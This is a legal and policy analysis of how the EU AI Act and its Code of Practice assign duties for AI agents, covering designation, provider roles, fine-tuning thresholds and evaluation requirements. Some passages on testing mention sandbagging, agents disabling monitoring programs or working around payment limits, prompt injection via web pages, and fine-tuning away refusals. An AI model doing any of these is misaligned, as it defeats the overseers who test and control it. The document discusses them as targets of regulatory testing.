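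Trends in ability also suggest that more matters than the size of the first training run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues find a very similar break, but they used Epoch AI's data, so their result is hardly independent confirmation. If these two developments explain the faster progress, the compute count includes the reinforcement learning but not the long chains of steps that a model produces for each task.

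### Designation by the Commission

The usual reply is that lawmakers foresaw these gaps and created designation for them. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can place a model in the class whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include:

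- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to", under point (e);
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

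The European Commission writes in its FAQ entry that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" under point (e). This is the clearest official statement that agentic properties can change a model's legal class, though the Commission does not say how much autonomy would be enough. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a long list of tools would probably not be enough by itself. A weak model with access to two hundred tools may fail to use most of them.

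Designation is also slower than the presumption, because the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A capable agent could therefore be in wide use for months before anyone has to assess its model for systemic risks. If a provider's model crosses 10^25 FLOP and the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate that model too, but the duties then apply from the moment the model first met the condition, and the provider may be fined. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment at the earliest six months after the decision, and only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since.

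The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, but there is little public sign that it has used this power to close the gap for agents. The scientific panel did not exist until June 2026, so it could not have issued an alert before then. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news item of 25 November 2026, mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions and the panel's contribution to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. It mentions no alert or designation, but that is weak evidence that there were none, since a short news item can leave things out.

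Article 51(3) offers another remedy by empowering the Commission to change the threshold, or to add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a binding measure that supplements a law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission wrote its July 2025 guidelines on the assumption that no such act yet existed, and it did not announce one in its later statements on agents and on the panel. A benchmark for agents that providers could run themselves would help with the efficient models below 10^25 FLOP, because it could give providers a clear trigger for notification. But the Commission would have to specify the scaffold and the running time, because otherwise the same model could pass or fail depending on how it was tested.

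If the most capable models all exceed 10^25 FLOP, the presumption already covers them and the Commission has no reason to designate them, so the lack of visible designations need not mean that the system is failing. The Commission's capacity is a more serious concern. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The presumption requires only a compute figure from the provider, but before a model can be designated under point (e), someone has to identify it as suspicious, build or obtain a good scaffold for it and measure what it can do. This work would be needed much more often if leading labs could train their best models with less than 10^25 FLOP.

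### Can a scaffold create a systemic risk?

A more fundamental objection to designating a model because of what agents do with it is that Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of models. If a danger arises from the agents' tools, permissions or number, a provider could argue that it is a risk of the system and that the model rules do not cover it.

The argument is convincing for some dangers. A company could run a million copies of a simple agent to reserve every cheap seat on the Vienna–Venice line and resell them. The harm could be large, but it would come from the scaffold, the payment accounts and the scale of the operation, and a much weaker model would do the job just as well. Calling this harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models would read that phrase too broadly.

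An agent that breaks into the railway's servers also needs a scaffold, but the attack would fail if someone replaced the model with a weaker one and left everything else unchanged. The scaffold gives the model the opportunity to attack, but the danger depends on the model's unusual skill. Such a risk can be specific to high-impact capabilities even though it appears only when the model has tools. The Act does not prescribe this comparison, but it follows naturally from the word "specific", and evaluators could run it as an experiment.

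The wording of Annex XIII supports this reading, as does Recital 110. A model has no access to tools on its own, so the annex's reference to "the tools it has access to" makes sense only if the Commission may consider a model that someone has connected to tools. The annex guides designation under Article 51(1)(b) and cannot widen the definition in Article 3(65), but it is binding law, and an interpretation that leaves part of it without effect is hard to defend.

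It is less clear which tools count. A lab may offer its model with a search tool and a code interpreter, while a customer adds tools that control a warehouse or a power plant. Article 3(65) refers to reasonably foreseeable negative effects, which gives a sensible limit. A lab that trains its model to make function calls can foresee that customers will connect browsers, terminals and payment services. It can hardly foresee every custom connection to industrial machinery, although it may know that customers in that field use its model.

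The word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) seems to allow the Commission to designate a model of modest ability because very many people and businesses rely on agents built with it. The criteria on user numbers fit that reading. But a risk that any modest model could produce is hard to describe as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so the provider could seriously challenge the designation before the Court of Justice. The Commission could most safely defend designating a model that is both widely used and strong at agentic tasks.

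A designation also applies to the model in every product that uses it. If the Commission designated the model inside the Venice agent because hackers could use it with a terminal, it would be a systemic-risk model in that agent as well, even though the agent can only search for trips and pay for them. The lab would have to meet the duties in Article 55, and the start-up's agent would not become high-risk as a result.

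## Who owes the duties when an agent is built on another company's model

The duties in Chapter V normally stay with the lab as long as the start-up behind the Venice agent only calls the lab's model. That can change if the start-up trains the model further, or if the lab has excluded its model from the EU market.

### Provider, downstream provider, downstream modifier

The rules for AI systems bind several kinds of company, including deployers, importers and distributors, but the rules for general-purpose models "only regulate the 'provider'", according to the European Commission's FAQ. Under Article 3(3), a company can be a provider even if it has someone else develop the model or gives the model away.

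A downstream provider is the provider of an AI system that integrates a model. The start-up has this role whether or not it changes the model. The term "downstream modifier" comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines and does not appear in the Act. It means a company that changes a general-purpose model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. If the start-up trains the lab's model on past bookings, it is both, but it becomes the provider of a model only if the change is large enough.

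Other companies in the chain usually have no duties under Chapter V. The European Commission does not treat an online repository as the provider of the models that developers upload to it. It also says in the FAQ that an employer who buys staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not a provider and does not have to check whether the model complies. By the same reasoning, a travel agency that uses the Venice agent at its counter would not have to check the lab's compliance documents.

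### Using a model without changing it

If the lab supplies its model to the start-up inside the EU, as in case B, then under the guidelines the lab is the provider of the model and the start-up is the provider of the system.

The answer is less obvious if the lab first supplies the model outside the EU. Suppose the lab and the start-up are both in Singapore, and the start-up builds its agent there and launches it in Vienna a year later. The European Commission then considers the model placed on the EU market at launch, because it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. The lab becomes the model's provider, although only its customer decided to enter the EU. Under Article 54, a lab outside the EU should appoint a representative in the EU before its model reaches the market there, which is difficult if the lab learns of the launch only afterwards.

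The lab can protect itself by excluding the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover systems that others build on the model and intend to sell in the EU. A licence that only barred companies based in the EU would probably not be enough, since products built in Singapore could still reach users in Vienna.

If the lab has properly excluded the EU and the start-up launches there anyway, the Commission regards the start-up as the provider of the model. The start-up would have to document the model's training and publish a summary of the training data, though it had access to neither. If the model poses systemic risk, the start-up would also have to carry out the evaluations and risk assessments in Article 55. Companies that modify a model can limit much of this work to their own modification, but the start-up has modified nothing,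 so it could owe more than a company that retrained the model at great expense. It could hardly comply without help from the lab, which has refused to serve the EU, so in practice the rule comes close to a ban on the launch.

The legal basis for the Commission's reading is weak, however. Article 3(3) describes a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the start-up did neither. The reading prevents a model from being used in the EU with no one responsible for it, which is a sensible aim, but the wording of the definition would support a start-up that challenged the reading before the Court of Justice.

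### The one-third test

Under Recital 97, companies can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one. The Act does not specify when that happens, as the law firm Freshfields points out, although it does have a rule for companies that substantially modify high-risk systems. The European Commission's guidelines fill that gap for models. Under paragraph 62, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under paragraph 63, an indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

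For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is

5 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Reaching this threshold takes a huge amount of training. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token implies that it was originally trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and a modifier would have to train it on another 7 trillion to become a provider. If the start-up instead trains it on 50,000 past bookings of 2,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens, it uses 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about one seventy-thousandth of the threshold.

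The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would penalise companies for choosing large models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, apparently from the draft stage. The start-up would have crossed it after training on little more than a billion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the current criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

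If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the lab used and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and 10^23 FLOP for others.

| Original model | Does the modifier know its training compute, or can it estimate it? | Line for the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
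| The same model | No | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Systemic risk by designation, 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same model | No | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| No systemic risk, 9 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The same model | No | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying the first model is therefore a provider if it neither knows nor can estimate the lab's figure, but not if it knows the figure, even if the modified model is identical in both cases. The effect can be reversed for the designated model, since a company that spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP is a provider only if it knows or can estimate the original compute.

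Labs have to report their training compute to the AI Office on request, but the Commission does not list it in the documentation they must give to companies building on their models. A modifier that knows the number of parameters still has to guess the amount of training data, which is risky. If the true figure for the first model were 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24, and the company that spent 5 × 10^24 would have been a provider all along. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, sensibly advises companies to record why they think their changes stay below the threshold.

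Which compute a modifier should count is also uncertain. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, it uses a broader cumulative measure that includes compute used to generate private training data. The difference could be large for agents. A company may let a model attempt a million bookings and then train it on the successful ones, with most of the compute going into the attempts. That compute probably counts if the model carries systemic risk, but may not otherwise.

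The guidelines also don't settle whether successive modifications add up. Four rounds of training at 5 × 10^24 FLOP each are individually below the threshold of 1.7 × 10^25 but exceed it together. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. That is prudent, because if each round counted separately, a company could avoid the duties by dividing its training into stages.

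A modifier that becomes a provider has lighter duties than the lab, at least under Article 53. Recital 109 limits those duties to the modification, so the company can add a description of its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and public summary need only cover the new data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, and the Commission's guidelines do not repeat the limit for these duties. The limit would also be hard to apply, because nobody can test a modification for dangerous abilities without testing the whole modified model.

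### Can a scaffold make its builder a model provider?

Writing a scaffold takes no training compute. If the start-up adds a browser, a memory and a planner that checks each step, the indicator in paragraph 63 stays at zero, even if the agent now completes nine out of ten trips and the bare model completed none.

One can still argue that the start-up is a provider. Paragraph 62 refers to a significant change in capabilities, and a good scaffold can clearly cause one. The compute figure in paragraph 63 is only an indicator, and Orrick also reads it as one possible trigger. The Commission describes fine-tuning as "one way" of modifying a model, which implies there are others.

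I would not be the start-up's lawyer who lost sleep over this, though.

The word "modification" in paragraph 62 refers to a change to the model, and a scaffold does not change any of the model's parameters. The Commission also writes that a company may modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", so it treats modification and integration as separate acts. Connecting a model to tools is integration, which makes the start-up the provider of the agent, not of the model.

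The Commission's General FAQ sets an even narrower test. It says companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. That overstates the guidelines, which call the figure indicative, but it shows how the Commission expects to apply them. The duties would also fit agent builders badly, since a scaffold has no training data to summarise.

The principle in paragraph 62 applies more strongly when a low-compute modification changes the model's parameters. Suppose a company downloads a systemic-risk model and trains it on a few thousand examples until it stops refusing to write attack software. The training uses negligible compute, but it could change the systemic risk significantly in the ordinary sense of the word. The Commission could reasonably treat that company as a provider despite the indicator. It would have a much weaker case against a company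 that achieved a similar result with prompts and tools alone.

### Fine-tuning through a lab's API

Many companies fine-tune a model without ever having a copy of it. The start-up might upload its 50,000 bookings through the lab's API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model. The lab's computers then train the model and store the new parameters, and the start-up can use the resulting version only through the API.

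According to a footnote in the guidelines, the European Commission decides case by case whether the lab or the customer has modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. Here, that suggests the lab is the modifier. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies. If the lab is the modifier, the test therefore does not apply, and the customised version would be part of the lab's original model, however much training was involved.

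But the start-up chose the data and the purpose, and the definition of a provider includes companies that have a model developed for them. In its FAQ, the European Commission says contracts can help show under whose authority a model was trained. A start-up that commissioned a very large training run and specified the result in detail might therefore count as the provider, even though the lab held the weights. If the start-up instead downloaded the weights and ran the training on rented machines, it would be the modifier under almost any reading of the rules.

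The fine-tuning takes only 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so the start-up does not become a model provider under the one-third test in any of these arrangements. The lab has to keep its documentation up to date if it did the fine-tuning itself, but possibly nobody has to document fine-tuning done by the start-up.

Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for such smaller changes, and warns that the transparency rules could otherwise fail. The guidelines give this limited support. They extend a model's lifecycle to later development by the provider or on its behalf, but say that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies it. A lab could reasonably argue that the model it must document does not include a customer's independent changes. Orrick also mentions an exception for a modified model that the customer sells under its own name, but this is hard to reconcile with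 paragraph 62, under which a modifier becomes a provider only by making a significant change.

### What the builder and the lab must tell each other

The European Commission says that labs must proactively provide the documentation they owe to downstream companies under Article 53(1)(b). Based on Annex XII of the Act, it covers:

- the model's intended tasks and the lab's acceptable use policy;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the types and formats of input and output;
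- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed for integration;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the lab selected it.

For an agent, the third item should cover how the model makes function calls and what the scaffold must send back. The list does not include evaluation results, which belong in the separate technical documentation that the lab keeps for the AI Office under Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI. The start-up may therefore never see a test of how often the model exceeds a spending limit. It could still argue that it needs some such figure to understand the model's limitations, since a bare list of specifications may not meet the standard in Article 53(1)(b).

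*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that the builder of an agent "inherits a duty to obtain" the Article 53 documentation and use it in its own risk management. This is too broad, because Article 53 obliges the lab to supply the information but does not oblige the customer to ask for it, and the risk-management duty in Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its provider will need the information to comply. Neither article requires the provider of the Venice agent, which is not high-risk, to obtain the information, though ignoring it would be unwise.

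*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) recommends that labs state clearly whether their model is suitable for high-risk uses, and under what conditions. It also points to the voluntary contract terms that the AI Office may develop under Article 25(4), and to existing sample clauses for public procurement. Standard terms would help small companies most, since they have little power to negotiate with a leading lab.

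If the lab withholds the documentation, the start-up can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office under Article 89(2). The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a dedicated channel that the Commission has opened for such complaints. The channel accepts complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so a start-up could also use it to report a lab that had neglected its safety duties.

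The start-up has to tell the lab much less. The Act does not require it to disclose which tools it has connected, how long the agent runs unattended or what has gone wrong. Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety and security chapter calls for labs to describe how AI systems integrate their models, but only as far as they know. A lab can see some of this in the function calls if it serves the model through its own API, but it may see nothing if it released the weights for download.

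Contracts can close part of this gap. Orrick suggests that labs restrict some kinds of fine-tuning and require customers to report modifications promptly, allow audits and supply documentation. Its advice is about modifications, but a lab could ask for the same information about scaffolds. The lab's duty to assess systemic risks extends to reasonably foreseeable uses, and the lab can foresee more uses if its customers tell it what they are building.

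### What the open-source exemption removes

The start-up might instead download an open model and run it on its own machines. If that model qualifies for the open-source exemption, its provider is exempt from both documentation duties in Article 53, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Models with systemic risk cannot qualify for the exemption.

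The start-up still receives some information about the model, because the exemption applies only if information about the model's use is public. In the European Commission's view, this must include at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it. But under the exemption, the model's developer doesn't have to keep detailed records of training and testing or hand them over when the AI Office asks.

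Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. A licence fails if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement once a product has many users. The provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access or offers the model only on its own paid platform. It may still sell optional extras, including additional tools, alongside a freely available model. So a lab could give away a model, sell a scaffold for it and keep the exemption for the model. The scaffold and model together would still be an AI system, to which separate duties apply.

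Contractual remedies for missing information are harder to use here. Orrick warns that reporting duties and limits on modification could cause a provider to lose its exemption. However, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights.

If the start-up modifies an exempt model so heavily that it becomes a provider, and keeps its own version closed, it would have to document the modification. The original provider would still owe no technical documentation for the rest of the model. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* names both open-source models and fine-tuning along the supply chain as places where the scope of the rules may create loopholes, and this case is an example involving both.

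### Proposals for sharing the duties

Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a modification does. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a broader test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the change introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. Under such a test, the company that trained a model to write attack software could not avoid the Act's duties just because the training used little compute.

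The proposal is less clear on how to treat companies that only build scaffolds. Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model from prompts and settings, through retrieval and customised chatbots, to fine-tuning and distillation. A scaffold with payment tools has no obvious place in this ranking because it leaves the model unchanged, as a prompt does, but can change the consequences of using the model more than most fine-tuning does.

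Hacker and Holweg's proposals on testing are more useful for agents. In what they call federated compliance, the lab tests the base model with standard benchmarks, and the customer tests the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. The lab also keeps a copy of the base model so that investigators can repeat a harmful case and see whether the original behaves the same way. If it behaves differently, they would usually attribute the fault to the customisation, unless the lab had failed to warn of a known limitation.

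The comparison works well for fine-tuning. But with an agent, the base model may behave perfectly in a chat window and the payment code may pass all its own tests, yet the two together may still spend €310. Replaying the case with the base model alone would wrongly clear the lab if the model tends to stop following instructions after forty steps. Investigators would need to run the same scaffold with different models and the same model in different scaffolds, which requires the two companies to share more than the Act obliges them to.

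In *Ahead of the Curve* (June 2025), published by the think tank The Future Society, Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet propose that, for agents, model providers build the basic safeguards, system providers adapt them to the product, and deployers follow them in use. *Regulating AI Agents* extends their analysis. In the Venice example, the lab would train the model to respect spending limits, the start-up would enforce the €250 limit in its payment code, and the travel agency would have an employee approve unusual bookings. This division of labour is sensible, but Chapter V imposes only the lab's share, and the Venice agent is not high-risk, so the Act would leave most of the rest to the start-up's own judgement.

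Placing more of the burden on labs also has advantages. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) observes that many labs already say they monitor downstream activity, and that some leave a safety margin in their assessments or experiment with modifications to see whether they increase risk. But labs cannot predict every modification, and they have little control over models that anyone can download. If labs were responsible for everything their customers did, they might forbid all modifications, even harmless ones. The regulator might also be unable to act directly against a customer whose changes had made a model dangerous.

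The same work notes that a lab could set up a separate subsidiary to fine-tune its model. The Commission's guidelines partly cover this case, because they treat development on the lab's behalf as the lab's own. They have no similar rule for an independent company that takes a lab's model, does no further training and builds an agent far more capable than anything the lab has tested.

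## What must be tested: the model alone or the model as an agent

The lab is the only company that Chapter V might require to find out beforehand what its customers' agents could do. The relevant duties are in Article 55(1)(a) and (b).

### What Article 55 requires

Point (a), as worded on the legal website activemind.legal, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing "of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from the model's development, release or use.

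To test whether the model can attack railway booking software, a lab could describe a server and grade the model's written plan for breaking in. It could also build a copy of the server, connect the model to a terminal, leave it running for six hours and check whether it got in. Both are adversarial tests of the same model with the same parameters. The written test mainly measures knowledge, while the practical one also shows whether the model can recover from a failed attempt and carry a plan through dozens of steps.

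Tests under Article 55(1)(a) have to serve the purpose stated there, and testing a model without a terminal may miss a risk that appears only with one. A lab could argue that the cheaper test, without a terminal, is enough because point (a) mentions only the model, and a model with a terminal is already an AI system. Point (b) also counts against this argument because it extends to the model's use.

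The European Commission's *Recital 114* page gives some support to the broader reading. Under the recital, the duties apply whether a provider offers the model "as a standalone model or embedded in an AI system or a product". That wording covers a lab that sells only finished agents, but it does not clearly oblige the lab to test those agents, since the lab could test the model separately. The recital also mentions monitoring after release and cooperation with other companies in the value chain, which would make little sense if the lab had to consider only the model alone.

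### How the Code brings tools into the test

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is much more specific. Under recital (b) of its safety and security chapter, the chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". But under the same recital, those providers' assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the other software that may surround the model and the computing resources available while it runs.

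The stated reason is that these things influence the model's effects, including how well its safeguards work. For example, a filter may block a request to attack a server when a user types it into a chat, but miss it when a scaffold has split it into harmless-looking steps.

The scaffold is therefore part of the test conditions, and the lab does not have to certify it as a product. Similarly, a tyre maker tests its tyres on a moving car without certifying the car.

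Under the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". For example, the same model can have a chatbot version, a version with a code interpreter and a version with a browser. When signatories assess systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

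This is broader than recital 97 of the Act, under which a model becomes a system when someone adds further components. The two are compatible if the browser is a system component that also defines a version of the model for testing purposes. The glossary clearly covers versions that the lab itself offers, but it doesn't specify who must have added the tools. One could therefore argue either way about whether the Venice agent contains a separate "version" of the lab's model because the start-up connected it to a payment service.

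### From a list of risks to a test plan

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment at least once before they place a model on the market. They start by listing possible risks and what could cause them. The causes that Samwald and colleagues list in Appendix 1.3 include the capabilities to operate autonomously, plan far ahead, use tools and control physical systems. The list also covers tendencies, such as colluding or coming into conflict with other AI systems, and affordances, which are what a model's configuration and setting let it do. Access to tools, weak human oversight and interactions with other AI systems are listed as affordances.

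The difference between a capability and an affordance matters for agents. A model that can fill in a payment form correctly has the capability to pay for a hotel, and it gains the affordance when someone connects it to a payment service. If a lab withholds that connection, the model still has the capability, and a customer can then supply the connection.

Appendix 1.3 lists only potential sources of risk, so an entry there does not by itself require a test. Appendix 1.4 is stricter and names four risks that every signatory must analyse for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model.

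A model that only returns text to a chat window has few ways to resist being switched off. To test for loss of control, evaluators will usually need an agent, or a simulation of one, with files it could copy and a monitoring program it could disable.

For each risk, the lab writes scenarios and then runs evaluations that are at least state of the art. Under Measure 3.2, it may choose among many methods, including question sets, red-teaming, simulations and task-based tests, but it must include some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The evaluations must also have what the Code calls external validity, meaning their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A lab that expects most customers to run its model in agents would struggle to show external validity with chat-only tests.

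### Matching the tools that people will use

The most important passage for agents is Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities before measuring them. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of under-elicitation, where a poor set-up makes the model look weaker than it is, and the risk of deception by the model, such as sandbagging, where it underperforms because it has detected the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest adjusting things such as the scaffolding, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the compute used at run time.

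The appendix then sets two minimum standards.

1. The lab must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If criminal groups have good hacking scaffolds, the lab needs one too, even if its own product has no terminal.
2. It must match the context in which it expects people to use the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". It has to consider integrations that are planned for the model. It also has to consider those already in use for similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own.

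The second standard covers case B. If the lab knows that travel companies connected its previous model to browsers and payment services, it has to test the new model with comparable tools before release, unless it can exclude the same use. A generic scaffold with a browser, a memory and a dummy payment service would probably be enough. The lab does not need the Venice agent's code, because "equivalent" does not mean identical.

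The condition about knowledge is a partial weakness, because a lab that asks its customers few questions will know of fewer integrations. But signatories must also gather outside information (market analyses are one suggested method), and recital (b) refers to what is foreseeable, not only to what the lab knows.

### How much a scaffold can change a result

Simple arithmetic shows why elicitation needs such detailed rules. Suppose a model gets each step of a 40-step job right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job. It will complete

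0.98^40 ≈ 45% of the jobs.

Now a developer adds a checker to the scaffold that catches and repairs half of the mistakes. Each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent completes

0.99^40 ≈ 67%.

The model is the same whether it is tested alone or as an agent, but repeated attempts can matter a great deal. If a model breaks into a test server in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This helps an attacker, who needs to get in only once, much more than someone booking a hotel, for whom ten attempts might mean several payments.

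Real agents are more complicated because their errors are not independent, but Apollo Research's forecasts suggest that the effect can be large. Apollo predicted that, at the start of 2026, lightly optimised agents would score 54% and heavily optimised agents 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair faults in real software. The forecasts compare two groups of agents rather than one model in two scaffolds, so some of the gap may have other causes.

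A difference of that size can determine which safeguards a lab needs. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests advanced models, shows how a developer might write the policy that the Code requires. In one version, a model reaches a risk tier for hacking if, when fully elicited, it solves with 50% reliability problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. If the model solved 40% of these problems with a plain scaffold and 60% with a better one, whether those checks applied would depend on which scaffold was used in testing.

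To allow for this uncertainty, the Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of possible under-elicitation and of improvements in capability after the test, but the Code does not specify how large it must be.

### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

The Act leaves room for a lab to do all the testing itself, since recital 114 refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". By default, Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, and the Code's rules on elicitation also apply to that work. The evaluators need adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period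 for most risks and methods.

A lab can proceed without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is that it searched early and found no qualified ones, though it must then treat the results as more uncertain. The second is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the process. For this second exemption, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known difference, including in its affordances, that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk. A model could therefore lose that exemption if it gained a powerful tool, even if its parameters stayed the same.

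The lab sets out its results in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. For an agentic model, the report should make clear:

- what the model can reach, and how the lab expects people to use it;
- what the lab does not know about how others will build it into their systems;
- how the lab elicited the model's abilities in each relevant evaluation;
- how the risk compares with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
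- under what foreseeable conditions the case for accepting the risk would fail.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In an agentic test, a sample can be a trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps. An official could tell from it whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because the browser in the test set-up was broken.

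The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny of the labs' safety practices.

### A lab adds a browser and payments

Suppose a lab releases a systemic-risk model in March as a chatbot with no access to other services. In June, the lab wants to let the same model browse the web and make payments. Nobody has retrained the model, so its parameters and training compute are unchanged.

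Whether the lab has to repeat the assessment depends partly on what it told the AI Office in March. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give "access to additional tools" and more compute at run time as examples of changes that can do so. Access to a weather service would hardly count, but access to a browser would if the lab had argued in its March report that the model could not contact outside servers.

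If the lab was already planning the browser in March, it should have tested the model with one then, under the second minimum standard for elicitation. It may now reuse any results that are still appropriate. Otherwise, it has to go through the full process again, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. A sensible test plan would cover at least these points:

- Cyber offence: evaluators repeat the hacking tasks with the browser, on copies of real services.
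- Loss of control: they block a payment and observe whether the agent stops, asks for help or looks for a way around the limit. They should also test whether it uses the payment tool to rent computers, because extra computing power is a source of risk in its own right.
- Harmful manipulation: they check whether the agent can create accounts and send tailored messages to large numbers of people.
- Weapons: older tests of the model's knowledge may still be valid, but the lab now needs to know whether the agent can order dangerous materials.
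- Safeguards: they put hostile instructions on web pages and see whether the agent follows them.

The lab has to finish the assessment and the updated report before it makes the tools available on the market. If testing takes 20 business days, the lab needs about four weeks. If it first has to find outside evaluators through a public call of the same length, it needs about eight weeks, so it should start by mid-April for a mid-June launch.

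The lab can send the AI Office its updated report after the launch. The report is due within five business days of "a confirmed update", meaning one that has received the required internal approvals. If managers approve the report on a Friday and the tools go live on Monday, the report is due on the Friday after launch. The lab may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers the lab to be acting in good faith. The Code thus requires the lab to complete its tests before launch, but gives the Office no fixed period in which to object.

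The start-up behind the Venice agent can request up-to-date technical documentation, which should cover the new tools, but it has no right to the Model Report. Signatories of the transparency chapter must normally supply the documentation within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Not every update has a deadline before launch:

| What changes | When the lab must finish the update |
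|---|---|
| The lab deliberately changes the model it offers, for example by adding a browser, and undermines its earlier case | Before it makes the change available on the market |
| Customers begin to use the model in a materially different way that undermines the case | Within a reasonable time after the lab learns of it |
| A serious incident or near miss with the same or a similar model undermines the case | Within a reasonable time after the lab learns of it |
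| None of these, but the model is among the lab's most capable on the market | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have stayed the same, if the lab will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The first exception is unavailable when a model gets new tools, because they change its affordances.

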